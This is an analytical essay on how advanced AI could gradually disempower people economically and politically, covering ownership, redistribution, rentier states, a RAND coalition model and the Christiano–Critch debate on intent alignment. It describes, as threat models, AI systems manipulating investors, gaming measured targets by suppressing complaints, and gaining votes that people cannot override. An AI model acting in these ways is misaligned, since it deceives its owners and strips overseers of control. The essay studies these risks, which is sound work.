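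The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If people saved enough for their capital to grow by 9 per cent a year, they would still control about 78 per cent after a century. The calculation also assumes that such growth could continue for 100 years, which is doubtful on a finite planet.

Above all, the example requires capital that people do not direct. If people own the shares of the AI-run firms and can tell the firms what to do, they control 100 per cent of the total capital throughout. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how the owners lose control of those first 10 units.

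### Legal title and actual control

Kulveit and colleagues say little about this step. They mention that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", citing Alexander's essay on the ascended economy, but they do not establish how much capital would escape human control, or how soon.

People could remain the legal owners of companies without having any real control over them. A retired teacher might hold units in a pension fund where software picks the investments and casts the fund's votes at shareholder meetings, while other software runs the companies the fund invests in. She is legally one of the owners, but she has never heard of most of the companies and couldn't judge their plans if she had. Similarly, a foundation might own a company's shares while the same AI system runs both. The law might still name human trustees, but if they approve whatever the system proposes, the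 system effectively owns itself, even though no court has recognised it as a person.

A useful test is whether the owners can stop the firm, replace its human or AI managers, and take their money out. The teacher may meet more of these conditions than it seems. She can probably sell her units, and if enough investors sell, the companies will find it harder to raise money. Ordinary shareholders have delegated decisions for generations without losing their property, because fund managers compete for their savings and courts punish managers who steal. If an AI manager does what its owners want, delegating to it might even improve their control.

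These safeguards are weaker when a firm no longer needs outside money. A low share price does little harm to a company that funds its expansion from profits, and if it pays no dividends, its owners grow rich only on paper. Shareholders can in principle vote to distribute the profits, but they may put this off year after year because the money would grow faster inside the firm. The delay would be voluntary, and they could reverse it as long as their votes could still force a payout when they wanted one.

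So ownership is a strong answer to the claim that people must lose influence when they lose their jobs, but mainly for people who own something. The 90 units in the example could belong to everyone equally or to a few thousand families, and a dispatcher with no savings or other assets loses nearly all of her economic influence when she loses her job.

### Redistribution

Governments could respond by taxing the owners of capital and paying everyone an income, or by giving everyone shares. If people then spent the money as they liked, firms would still have to compete for their business. Redistribution can therefore preserve people's influence as well as their income, and there would be plenty to redistribute in an economy growing as fast as the one Korinek and Suh model.

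If labour's share of national income fell from 60 per cent to 10, replacing the lost pay would mean transferring half of national income every year. The recipients would have less bargaining power than they had as workers, because they could no longer respond to a cut in their income by withdrawing their work. They would have to rely on their vote, and on a government that no longer depended on them for taxes.

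### Comparative advantage and the demand for people

When people fear that machines will leave them with nothing to do, economists usually reply that trade benefits even a partner who is worse at everything, as long as the better partner's time is limited. In the translator's case, suppose computing power is so scarce that an hour of it could earn $60 designing medicines. Nobody would then use that hour for translation for less than $60, so the translator could go on charging $40, even though the program translates better than she does.

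The shortage of computing power protects the translator. Korinek and Suh examine this in another extension of their model, in which each new machine suits only one type of task. When software first becomes able to do a task, there are too few suitable chips, so people continue to do the work. Chip owners earn very high returns and build more. Wages fall as the chips arrive, until machines have taken over the task entirely. After that, wages can rise again if people have other work to move to. If they don't, the translator is again competing with a program at $3 an hour. Comparative advantage implies that she can find some useful work at some price, but that price may be too low to live on.

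Customers may also prefer human workers. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for humans after machines can do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. But the preference may weaken. If an AI judge were demonstrably fairer than human judges, a defendant might reasonably object to being tried by a person.

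Holding back automation more generally would sacrifice more output over time. In the baseline AGI version, a planner who wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would begin to slow automation in about the fourteenth year, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all of what it could have produced. The economy of any country that slowed automation this way would shrink relative to the economies of countries that did not.

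Selling human services to other people also doesn't increase people's combined share of the economy. When a person buys a ticket to hear a human pianist, the pianist is paid, but people as a whole have no more money than before. If people control 8 per cent of the world's capital, they can keep one another employed as pianists, priests and kindergarten teachers without that share growing. To increase it, they would have to sell something to the AI-run part of the economy. Judges might do so if the law required AI-run firms to bring their disputes before human courts, but the judges' position would then depend on politics rather than the market.

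### Land, energy and other things in short supply

People could become 130 times richer and still be outbid for things whose supply doesn't grow with output. In the ownership example, total capital grows about 1,500-fold in a century. If the price of land rises in proportion, a person with 130 times the wealth can afford less than a tenth as much land as before. The same would apply to minerals, and to energy if its supply were limited. Mass-produced goods would be extremely cheap, but people who didn't already have a garden might be unable to afford one.

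Scarcity of this kind also makes wages more fragile. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in their business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, although there are still tasks that only people can do. The fixed resource limits how much it pays to invest in new machines, so investment fails to keep up with automation. Rapid technical progress could have the opposite effect. If machines also automate research, wages can rise again after a collapse, even as labour's share of income continues to fall. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter eventually, but they do not have a model that combines them.

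Rising food prices are one way relative disempowerment might become absolute. Suppose a field grows $2,000 worth of wheat a year, and an AI-run firm offers the farmer $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. If enough farmers accept such offers, bread becomes expensive, and the translator on $3 an hour may be unable to afford it. She can still do useful work, but AI-run firms can outbid her for the land and energy needed to produce her food.

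The farmer, however, is now rich. People own nearly all the land at the start, and if they rent it out instead of selling it, they will receive what it earns for as long as they hold it. If land and minerals earned 10 per cent of all income, their owners would receive that share of the AI-run economy's income without working. Land may be the most durable economic source of influence, because cheap computing can't produce more of it. But people who own no land would benefit only if governments shared out the rent, and the farmer would keep her income only as long as courts and police enforced her title against a tenant that could afford to spend far more on lawyers than she could.

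## How would people lose political control?

The farmer with a valuable land title, the accountant whose job exists because of a rule and the dispatcher who lives on a public income would all need a government that took their side. Elections are one reason governments do so. Governments also need money, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to, and so far only people have been able to supply these.

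Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that relying on their citizens pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. A ruler who needed motivated recruits and skilled workers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the same need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies over about two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of Bangladesh in July 2024, when a revolution succeeded because the military would not fire on protesters.

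This dependence protects people only weakly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states that relied on their people for everything have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this reliance has limited how badly a state could treat its people without collapsing.

### Replacing taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Irwin and colleagues cite research finding that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue. They also give a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government could raise from these taxes, as a share of GDP: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how readily taxable earnings shrink as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and 9.5 per cent when they receive 10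 per cent.

A government in that position would have to tax AI systems or the profits they generate. Irwin and colleagues warn that it might fail, because multinational companies can move their digital assets to low-tax countries. It would then run short of money. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if it succeeds, because it would no longer need its workers' earnings to stay solvent.

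AI could also replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. A government that can identify the organisers of a protest in advance may never have to order anyone to fire on protesters. Cheap surveillance makes governments less dependent on voluntary compliance. Today a tax office can pursue a few thousand evaders but not half the country, whereas software could check everyone's accounts.

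Officials have influence because they apply the law with some discretion. A benefits officer can overlook a late form, and a clerk can tell a newspaper about an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if governments manage to control them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or resist on grounds of conscience. Citizens might get quicker and more honest public services as a result. Governments also have strong reasons to replace officials with AI systems, because doing so would save money and because they fear falling behind rival states.

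None of this requires a dominant system, because the tax software, the courts' software and the police drones could come from competing suppliers. Systems of intermediate capability could handle benefit claims and draft regulations, but an army without people would need more capable machines that could hold territory and repair one another. Officials would therefore probably lose their leverage well before soldiers and maintenance engineers did.

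### Elections that decide less

Suppose a transport minister receives a 900-page bill that one AI system has drafted and another has summarised. She can reject it, but she can't write an alternative without similar help. If voters replace her, her successor gets much the same recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues warn that any review of such advice may depend on more AI.

Ministers already rely on civil servants who know far more than they do. But civil servants can be questioned by a parliamentary committee and, unlike AI systems, are citizens who have to live under the laws they help make. AI advice might still sometimes strengthen a minister's position, because a minister who distrusts her department could get a second opinion from a rival AI system within minutes.

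*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could lose the ability to challenge its AI systems' recommendations while elections and budgets continue. The systems direct money towards whatever attracts public attention. Each visible crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and the most expert analysts leave. The government then has fewer people who can contest the next recommendation, so it delegates more.

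In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways of contesting decisions. These figures illustrate the argument but are poor forecasts, because they come from a model of an imagined future rather than from observations of any government.

AI could instead let voters decide more issues directly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes software that learns a citizen's views and helps her vote on hundreds of ballot questions, far more than she could study herself. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI would make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting proposals and mobilising supporters, but would also weaken the public deliberation that gives these votes legitimacy.

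Whether a voter with such a proxy gains influence depends on whether she would notice if it cast a wrong vote. She could check ten of her 300 votes at random. If she never checks, and millions of others use the same company's software, a slight bias in that software could decide a close referendum.

### The comparison with oil states

A *rentier state* gets much of its revenue from a source such as oil rather than from taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a precedent for a state funded by AI. Irwin and colleagues do too, but they overstate the case by writing that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are fairly rich countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens, and the question here is how much political say those citizens have.

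Ross (2001) tested the link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals showed a similar association, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since mines and oil wells need few workers and governments capture much of the income, while farming employs many people and the money usually goes to private growers.

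Ross considered several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand accountability. These governments can also spend more on internal security. And oil can make a country rich without the social changes that tend to produce democracy. The evidence for the tax explanation is mixed. Historians have linked the rise of representative government in early modern England and France to rulers' demands for tax. But Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little sign of this in the Middle East, where harsh taxes had caused revolts without creating pressure for democracy.

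Other researchers dispute the association itself. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no resource curse. In *The Big Oil Change*, Ross and a co-author reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They accept that the two may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect since about 1980. They attribute the change to developing countries' governments capturing oil income that foreign companies had previously taken. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three common measures of democracy and civil liberties.

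Some of the disagreement is about whether oil turns democracies into autocracies or helps existing autocracies survive. Ross's 2013 research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource income and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

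Norway is the best-known exception. Its fuel exports were worth about 13.5 per cent of GDP in 1995, which placed it sixteenth in Ross's ranking. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it went on taxing its people's incomes. This suggests that strong institutions can withstand a large income from sources other than taxpayers if they are in place before the income arrives.

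The oil evidence is therefore mildly reassuring about established democracies and more worrying about countries where people already have little power. But it may understate the danger from AI, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them as well as taxpayers. The comparison also holds only if governments capture the income from AI. If AI companies kept most of it, a government might depend heavily on them.

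### A committee with AI members

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to measure people's loss of control over collective decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

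A hypothetical council committee has five human members and decides by majority, so any of the ten possible groups of three can settle a question. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI could reduce people's control, and each would change this committee differently.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that people lose their roles in making decisions. For example, a five-member council might abolish two seats and give the work to software. Two members, rather than three, could then decide a vote, and residents would have fewer people to lobby.

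Under *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that decides. If the council adds four AI members to the original five people, a majority is five. The people can then win without AI support only if they all agree. The AI members need just one person's vote if they vote together. If the council adds a fifth AI member, a majority becomes six. From then on, people cannot win any vote without AI support, including a vote to remove the AI members.

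*Agenda control* limits the options people can vote on without changing how they vote. The committee has to choose a site for a school, and software reduces 40 possible sites to a shortlist of three. Any three members can still choose among those, but no group of members can choose one of the other 37. Human officials have always written shortlists too, so the loss of control depends on whether anyone can and does look at the full list. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms because people would not know what the AI had excluded.

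In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Moon and Boudreaux hope to identify the earlier point at which a loss of control could become irreversible. That point is the fifth AI seat in the invented committee, but it would be much harder to find in a real government, where most AI systems would have influence without a formal vote.

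Boudreaux expects the loss to be permanent, mostly for practical reasons. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. An economic model summarised by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative supports the point about skills. In that model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI discourages them from learning, and the community's shared knowledge can fall past a tipping point.

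Boudreaux suggests watching for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. Overrides could also fall because the recommendations have improved. An auditor could test for this by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many of them people catch.

The approach assumes an analyst can identify who takes part in a decision and which groups could settle it. That is easy for a committee but hard for a minister who informally consults several AI systems. Social choice theory also usually takes people's preferences as given, so it is poorly suited to cases where AI changes what they want.

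### Changing what voters want

Culture affects political control mainly by shaping people's political preferences. People may increasingly get their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, and voters whose opinions come from such systems could freely choose policies that reduce their own influence. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" for this reason. People notice when they can't find work, but they may feel no loss if their values change.

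Harmful ideas have always needed human believers to spread, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the damage. An ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left to spread it. If AI systems could produce and pass on ideas by themselves, that limit might disappear. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with it became news stories and then training data, and a few lines of prompting could later reproduce it in another company's model.

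The argument that people could lose political control without noticing is hard to test. People's values also change when they read books, move to a city or hear a good argument, and a critic who dislikes the result can always claim that someone manipulated them. Better evidence of manipulation would be that people changed their minds because of false information, or objected once they learned how an AI system had influenced them.

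### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, governments and public opinion can weaken human control as well as protect it. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so a loss of control in one area might be corrected in another. But companies can also influence both governments and public opinion. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a freight company that replaced its dispatchers with AI could spend some of its extra profit on lobbying for weaker rules on automation and on advertising that made the rules look old-fashioned. Weaker rules would allow more automation, which would bring more profit.

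Such a loop does not have to end in a total loss of control. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose reduces their political influence by half a point, and each point of political influence they lose reduces their economic influence by another half point. An initial loss of 10 points of economic influence then grows to 13.3 points and stops. If both figures are 0.9 instead of 0.5, the loss grows to 52.6 points. If both are 1, it continues until people have no influence left.

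Economic losses could also increase people's political influence. Suppose people who lost their jobs became more politically active, so that each lost point of economic influence gained them half a point of political influence. If each point of political influence still changed economic influence by half a point, the initial 10-point economic loss would shrink to 8. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect harmful links but do not measure them, and nobody knows whether those links would be stronger than a public backlash.

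### Living on payments from the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using redistribution to make up for lost wages would move the problem instead of removing it, which they call shifting the burden. People who live on public payments lose the leverage they had as workers and taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them. It could, for instance, suspend the payments of anyone who joined a banned demonstration.

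Kulveit and colleagues think other remedies have the same problem. A government that regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect citizens from manipulation would have more power over what citizens heard. If voters decided more questions directly, manipulating their opinions would have a greater effect on policy.

Existing welfare states are a good reply to the worry about redistribution, because they show that people can depend on the state and still have political power. Retired people in many rich democracies rely on public pensions and can't go on strike, yet politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, a party that wanted to cut those payments would have even fewer supporters.

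However, today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who can strike over pensions. Pensioners' votes also matter because governments that lose elections leave office. They leave partly because soldiers, police and officials would probably stop obeying them if they stayed. If software did most of these people's work, the value of a pensioner's vote would depend partly on whose orders the software followed after an election.

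## Would it help if every AI system did what its owner wanted?

A pensioner would be safer if the software in the police force and the tax office reliably obeyed whichever government won the election, which is an example of intent alignment. Christiano thinks that aligning every system with its owner or user would remove most of the danger from a world of many AI systems. Critch thinks much of the danger would remain. They debated this in 2021 in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

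### An aligned firm in the production web

Christiano first considered AI systems aligned with the shareholders of the firms in Critch's production web. For most of the story, such a system would automate its firm, trade with other automated firms and invest heavily, as Critch describes. But it would be investing for the shareholders' benefit, so Christiano asked at what point the firm would start using its resources against them. If food and oxygen were running short, a loyal firm should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Its automated chief executive should also tell the board what was going wrong.

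Christiano thinks competition explains why firms produce and save a lot, but not what happens to the proceeds. People also compete with one another, and most of what they produce still ends up as things people want.

Critch replied that the failure arises in the dealings between firms, although each firm's automated chief executive follows its board's instructions throughout. At first the chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants but slows the company down. The board therefore tells it to carry on without the meetings, even though the chief executive may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle.

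Christiano did not accept that such a system is aligned. He wrote that keeping people happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want was "a paradigm example of being misaligned".

Part of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls add up. If each round of delegation preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, about 90 per cent remains after 1,000 rounds, 37 per cent after 10,000, and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that every shortfall compounds and nobody corrects any of them. Critch doubts that well-aligned systems would tend to become better aligned. Christiano also accepts that alignment comes in degrees, but he thinks a firm whose shareholders run out of oxygen is far from aligned with them.

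Another participant suggested that the two men might have different ideas of how much work the board meetings would involve. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame when boards stop having it corrected. If correcting the system takes a large fraction of the work that went into training it, the problem is the system's misalignment.

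The answer affects what researchers should work on. Christiano wants them to make alignment better and cheaper. Critch would rather they study how companies and countries with advanced AI can bargain with one another, because technology companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want.

### What loyal advisers could do

The researcher Carl Shulman sided with Christiano and made an argument about governments. A few large powers account for much of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. They regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Loyal AI advisers would tell these governments that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. The governments would be few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to be cautious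 and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared their motive to the wish to avoid nuclear war, which is much stronger than the wish to pay a fair share of the cost of climate policy.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, added that owners could ask loyal AI systems to solve the bargaining problem for them. Even a system that nobody had designed to cooperate would have reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Kosoy agreed that the question needed more research, but found it plausible that aligning each system with its own user would be enough.

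Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate a "supermajority" of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between two or more cultures will cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. Both men were giving personal judgements, not results derived from a model.

Shulman's advisers are superintelligent, so his argument applies less well to systems of intermediate capability. A program might run a freight company very well and still be bad at predicting what thousands of other companies and governments will do. Another commenter made a similar point by adapting Critch's story of two countries with automatic retaliation. In this version, the systems are loyal but less competent than the leaders believe, and they sincerely recommend the threats. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely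 to irreversibly delegate so much to such incompetent systems. The commenter was less sure, because the systems' good performance in other fields might mislead the leaders.

The argument about governments also works better for extinction than for disempowerment. A president who learns that she will die has a strong reason to act. If she learns instead that citizens will slowly lose their influence over the next 30 years, she may not mind, and a loyal adviser might even help her benefit from it.

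### Two firms with loyal advisers

A simple game shows how loyal advice can leave everyone worse off. Two firms each decide whether to keep people in control of their operations. The numbers measure how good each result is for a firm's owners, counting profits and the value they place on staying in charge.

| | Firm B keeps human control | Firm B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps human control** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
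| **Firm A gives it up** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Firm A's adviser considers what Firm B might do. If B keeps control, A gets 4 by giving up control and 3 by keeping it. If B gives up control, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by keeping it. Giving up control is better for A's owners either way, so a loyal adviser recommends it. B's adviser reasons in the same way, and the owners end up with 2 each when they would have had 3 each if both firms had kept control, even though both advisers were loyal and neither made a mistake.

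Now suppose the firms sign an agreement under which a firm that gives up human control pays a penalty of 1.5. A firm that gives it up alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping control. If the other firm has already broken the agreement, a firm gets 0.5 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping control. Both advisers now recommend keeping control, so neither firm pays the penalty and each gets 3.

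Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be above 2. Inspection could be difficult, because a firm might keep its human managers but have them approve whatever its AI systems decide.

The firms may not need a penalty if they face the same choice every year. Each can threaten to give up control permanently as soon as the other does. A firm that breaks the agreement then gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so its adviser will recommend keeping the agreement as long as the owners give each year at least half the weight of the year before. But the threat won't deter a firm if a single year's lead is enough to put the other out of business.

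Loyal advisers could help a great deal by noticing the trap, drafting the agreement and perhaps designing the inspections. But without some means of enforcement, each would still have to tell its owner that breaking the agreement was more advantageous than keeping it. Rival developers might jointly build a new AI system whose first duty was to enforce the agreement, but if it could overrule every firm and government, it would be a dominant system.

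The result also depends on how much a firm gets if it is the only one to give up control. If it got 2.5 instead of 4, it would do better to keep control whenever it expected the other firm to do so. The advisers would then only have to reassure each other, and talking might be enough. Christiano and Critch disagree partly about which of these games real firms would be playing.

### Keeping up with disloyal systems

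The discussion so far has assumed that every system is loyal to somebody, but some may pursue other ends. Christiano proposed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that people with aligned AI could generally keep their share of influence, because they could copy whatever a disloyal system with similar resources did to gain it. If loyal systems managed 90 per cent of the world's capital and disloyal ones 10 per cent, people should be able to keep roughly 90 per cent of the influence.

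The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail. Developers may find it easier to train an AI system for a goal that is easy to check, such as making money, than for a complicated human one. Institutions may also be easier to build around such goals, and groups with simple goals may find it easier to coordinate. People also have to stay alive and keep their judgement to decide later how to use their influence, so they have to guard against both physical attack and manipulation. A disloyal system doesn't have to protect anyone in this way. It could also threaten to destroy things that people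 value and it does not.

One reply to the assumption used a small game to show why equal strength may not be enough. Player A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. Player B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0, and both value mutual ruin at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or gamble, with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

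B would gamble if it got the chance, since a 60 per cent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A, which is 60 per cent of the 2 that A places on a victory for B. Gambling is worth 1.8 to A, and surrender is worth 2. So A surrenders, even though it could have gambled at the same odds as B. A surrenders because it cares what happens to the world if it loses, and people would often be in the same position against a system that did not care.

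A loyal system may also have to wait for its owner to approve each plan, while a disloyal one can act at once. Even if the system explains a good plan, the owner may reject it because she doesn't understand it. She could tell her system to use its own judgement, but then she would be in the same position as Critch's board, whose meetings were cancelled.

Christiano argued in the exchange with Critch that human wishes cost very little to satisfy. He imagined one person saving 95 per cent of her income in a world where the average saver puts aside 99 per cent. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, her share falls by just under a third. The people in the earlier ownership example lost ground much faster because they spent half of their returns. In a very rich economy,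 people could live well while spending a much smaller fraction of their returns.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring their wishes could give a large advantage early on. He described two cultures that both intend to preserve human values. In one, a group begins to favour efficient business practices over those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of the two cultures to meet and regulate it. The first culture pulls ahead, and the second feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. By then, the leaders of the first culture have little power to stop the group in their own culture.

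Christiano counts what a saver spends after she has earned her income, which is 5 per cent of it, while Critch counts board meetings and human checks, which raise the cost of earning it. At the tax firms, review made up about 21 per cent of the cost of each return, which was more than enough to lose every customer. Critch's case is strongest in industries where human control is a large part of the cost and customers care mainly about price.

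In a talk on the world after AGI, Joe Carlsmith, who writes on philosophy and AI risk, argued that good values might be inherently uncompetitive even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment. People who care about beauty or preventing suffering have to devote some resources to those goals, while agents with "locust-like" values put everything into growth and power. Christiano's calculation suggests that this handicap could be very small, but it would still matter if the competition never ended or if the most aggressive competitors were willing to fight.

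### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Owners also must be able to tell whether a system is aligned. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how they could get this wrong on a large scale. Trial and error works well for goals with quick, measurable results. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't learn how this way, because no quick result shows whether Bob ended up with the society he wanted. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals.

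In one of Christiano's examples, investors own shares in increasingly profitable corporations and sometimes try to use the money to change the world. Eventually their advisers learn to manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect. The investors have grown richer on paper without gaining more actual control over resources. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the future he expects if alignment fails to the life of a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. She doesn't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is happening and has nobody to hold accountable.

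In his example of law enforcement, the police aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and they eventually achieve this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. This could begin without any malice. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 600. One program improves patrols and prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall to 540. A rival program replaces the telephone line with a long online form. Burglaries stay at 1,000, but only half of the victims now report them, so reports fall to 500. A city that compares the programs by reported crime will buy the second one.

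The city can correct this mistake by surveying its residents about burglaries. But if suppliers then compete on the survey results, they may find ways to influence the answers. Christiano expects that for a while people will recognise such problems and improve the measures. Later the systems become too complicated for people to understand, so AI systems that work by trial and error take over choosing the measures. People may never agree on when things went wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for some time.

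Christiano presents this as a possible result of failing to solve intent alignment, so it isn't evidence that alignment would be insufficient. It does show how owners could end up with misaligned systems that pass every test they know how to apply. Competition would make the problem worse, since a city or company that spent years looking for a better measure would fall behind others that bought the systems already available. Christiano told Filan that people who disliked the results might have no comparably efficient alternative to AI, and that opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. He and Critch agree more on this point than their exchange suggests. Either better alignment or better agreements between competitors would make such a failure much less likely.

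### When the owners are few

Another commenter under Critch's post pointed out that serving a company and serving its shareholders are different things. A shareholder may live next to a factory whose pollution raises the share price but damages her lungs. Or she may own shares in two competing companies and lose money when one destroys the other. If each company's AI system tries to raise that company's value, none of them considers all her interests. She would need her own AI adviser, and enough votes for its advice to affect what the companies do.

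People who own nothing are in a weaker position. Suppose 1,000 people own all of the world's automated firms and every AI system obeys its owner perfectly. If yearly output had grown from 100 units to 10,000, as in the earlier example, the owners could give away 2 per cent of it, or 200 units, and everyone else would share twice what the whole world once produced. They would be well off, but they would have no means of their own to make the owners keep giving, so they would be disempowered even though every AI system was intent-aligned.

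Readers debated a case like this in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 follow-up to the work of Kulveit and colleagues. One reader argued that if alignment is solved, a few people with greatly enhanced abilities will probably determine much of the future, so human control survives in some form. Another replied that nobody is wise enough to hold that much power, because having it would change what they wanted. Both could be right, since the first was asking whether humanity would lose control to machines, and the second whether the few people left in control would use it well.

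A third reader asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. The reply was that people who do contribute care about their families and others who can't work. This gives some reason to hope that owners would be generous. But there are also many historical cases, noted in the same reply, of societies killing or sterilising people they considered a burden.

The "shell game" of the title is the habit of assuming that someone else's field will solve the problem. An economist, for example, may expect governments to redistribute the gains from AI. A political scientist may expect AI advisers to keep voters well informed, and an alignment researcher may expect economists to work out who gets the money. Each may be right to expect help from the others, but somebody has to show that the help would be enough. The same criticism can apply to people who work on intent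 alignment if they leave the question of ownership to politics.

Christiano does not think alignment would solve every problem. He told Filan that he also worried about how people will decide what they want once machines do much of the thinking. A society that developed badly might be content with the result, and nobody outside it could suggest starting again.

### Loyal advice and independence

In March 2026 Richard Ngo published *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, which criticises the economic style of reasoning that Christiano and Shulman often use. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists tend to ask what a small change would gain or lose, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. In one of his examples, moving American manufacturing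 abroad brought economic benefits but left even most American military supply chains dependent on production in China, America's main rival.

Ngo does not discuss intent alignment directly, but his argument gives a reason to doubt that loyal advisers would bargain successfully for their owners. Each side's share of a deal depends on what it could get without one. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 units together or 40 each on their own. If they split the gain of 20 evenly, each gets 50. If AI then lets the firm produce 90 on its own, while the worker's prospects elsewhere fall to 4, the gain from a deal is only 6, and an even split gives the worker 7 and the firm 93. The worker does this badly even with an adviser as loyal and clever as the firm's, because the worker would get so little without a deal.

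A good adviser might foresee this and recommend keeping some independence while that is still practical. Ngo's discussion of land taxes shows how difficult that could be. A group that owns its building outright can run it cheaply as a community centre. If the government replaces income tax with a tax on land value, the group owes as much as a shop on the same site would, and may have to become more commercial or leave. Economists like such a tax because it moves land into more productive use. Ngo objects that society learns a lot from groups that can ignore the market, such as the Amish.

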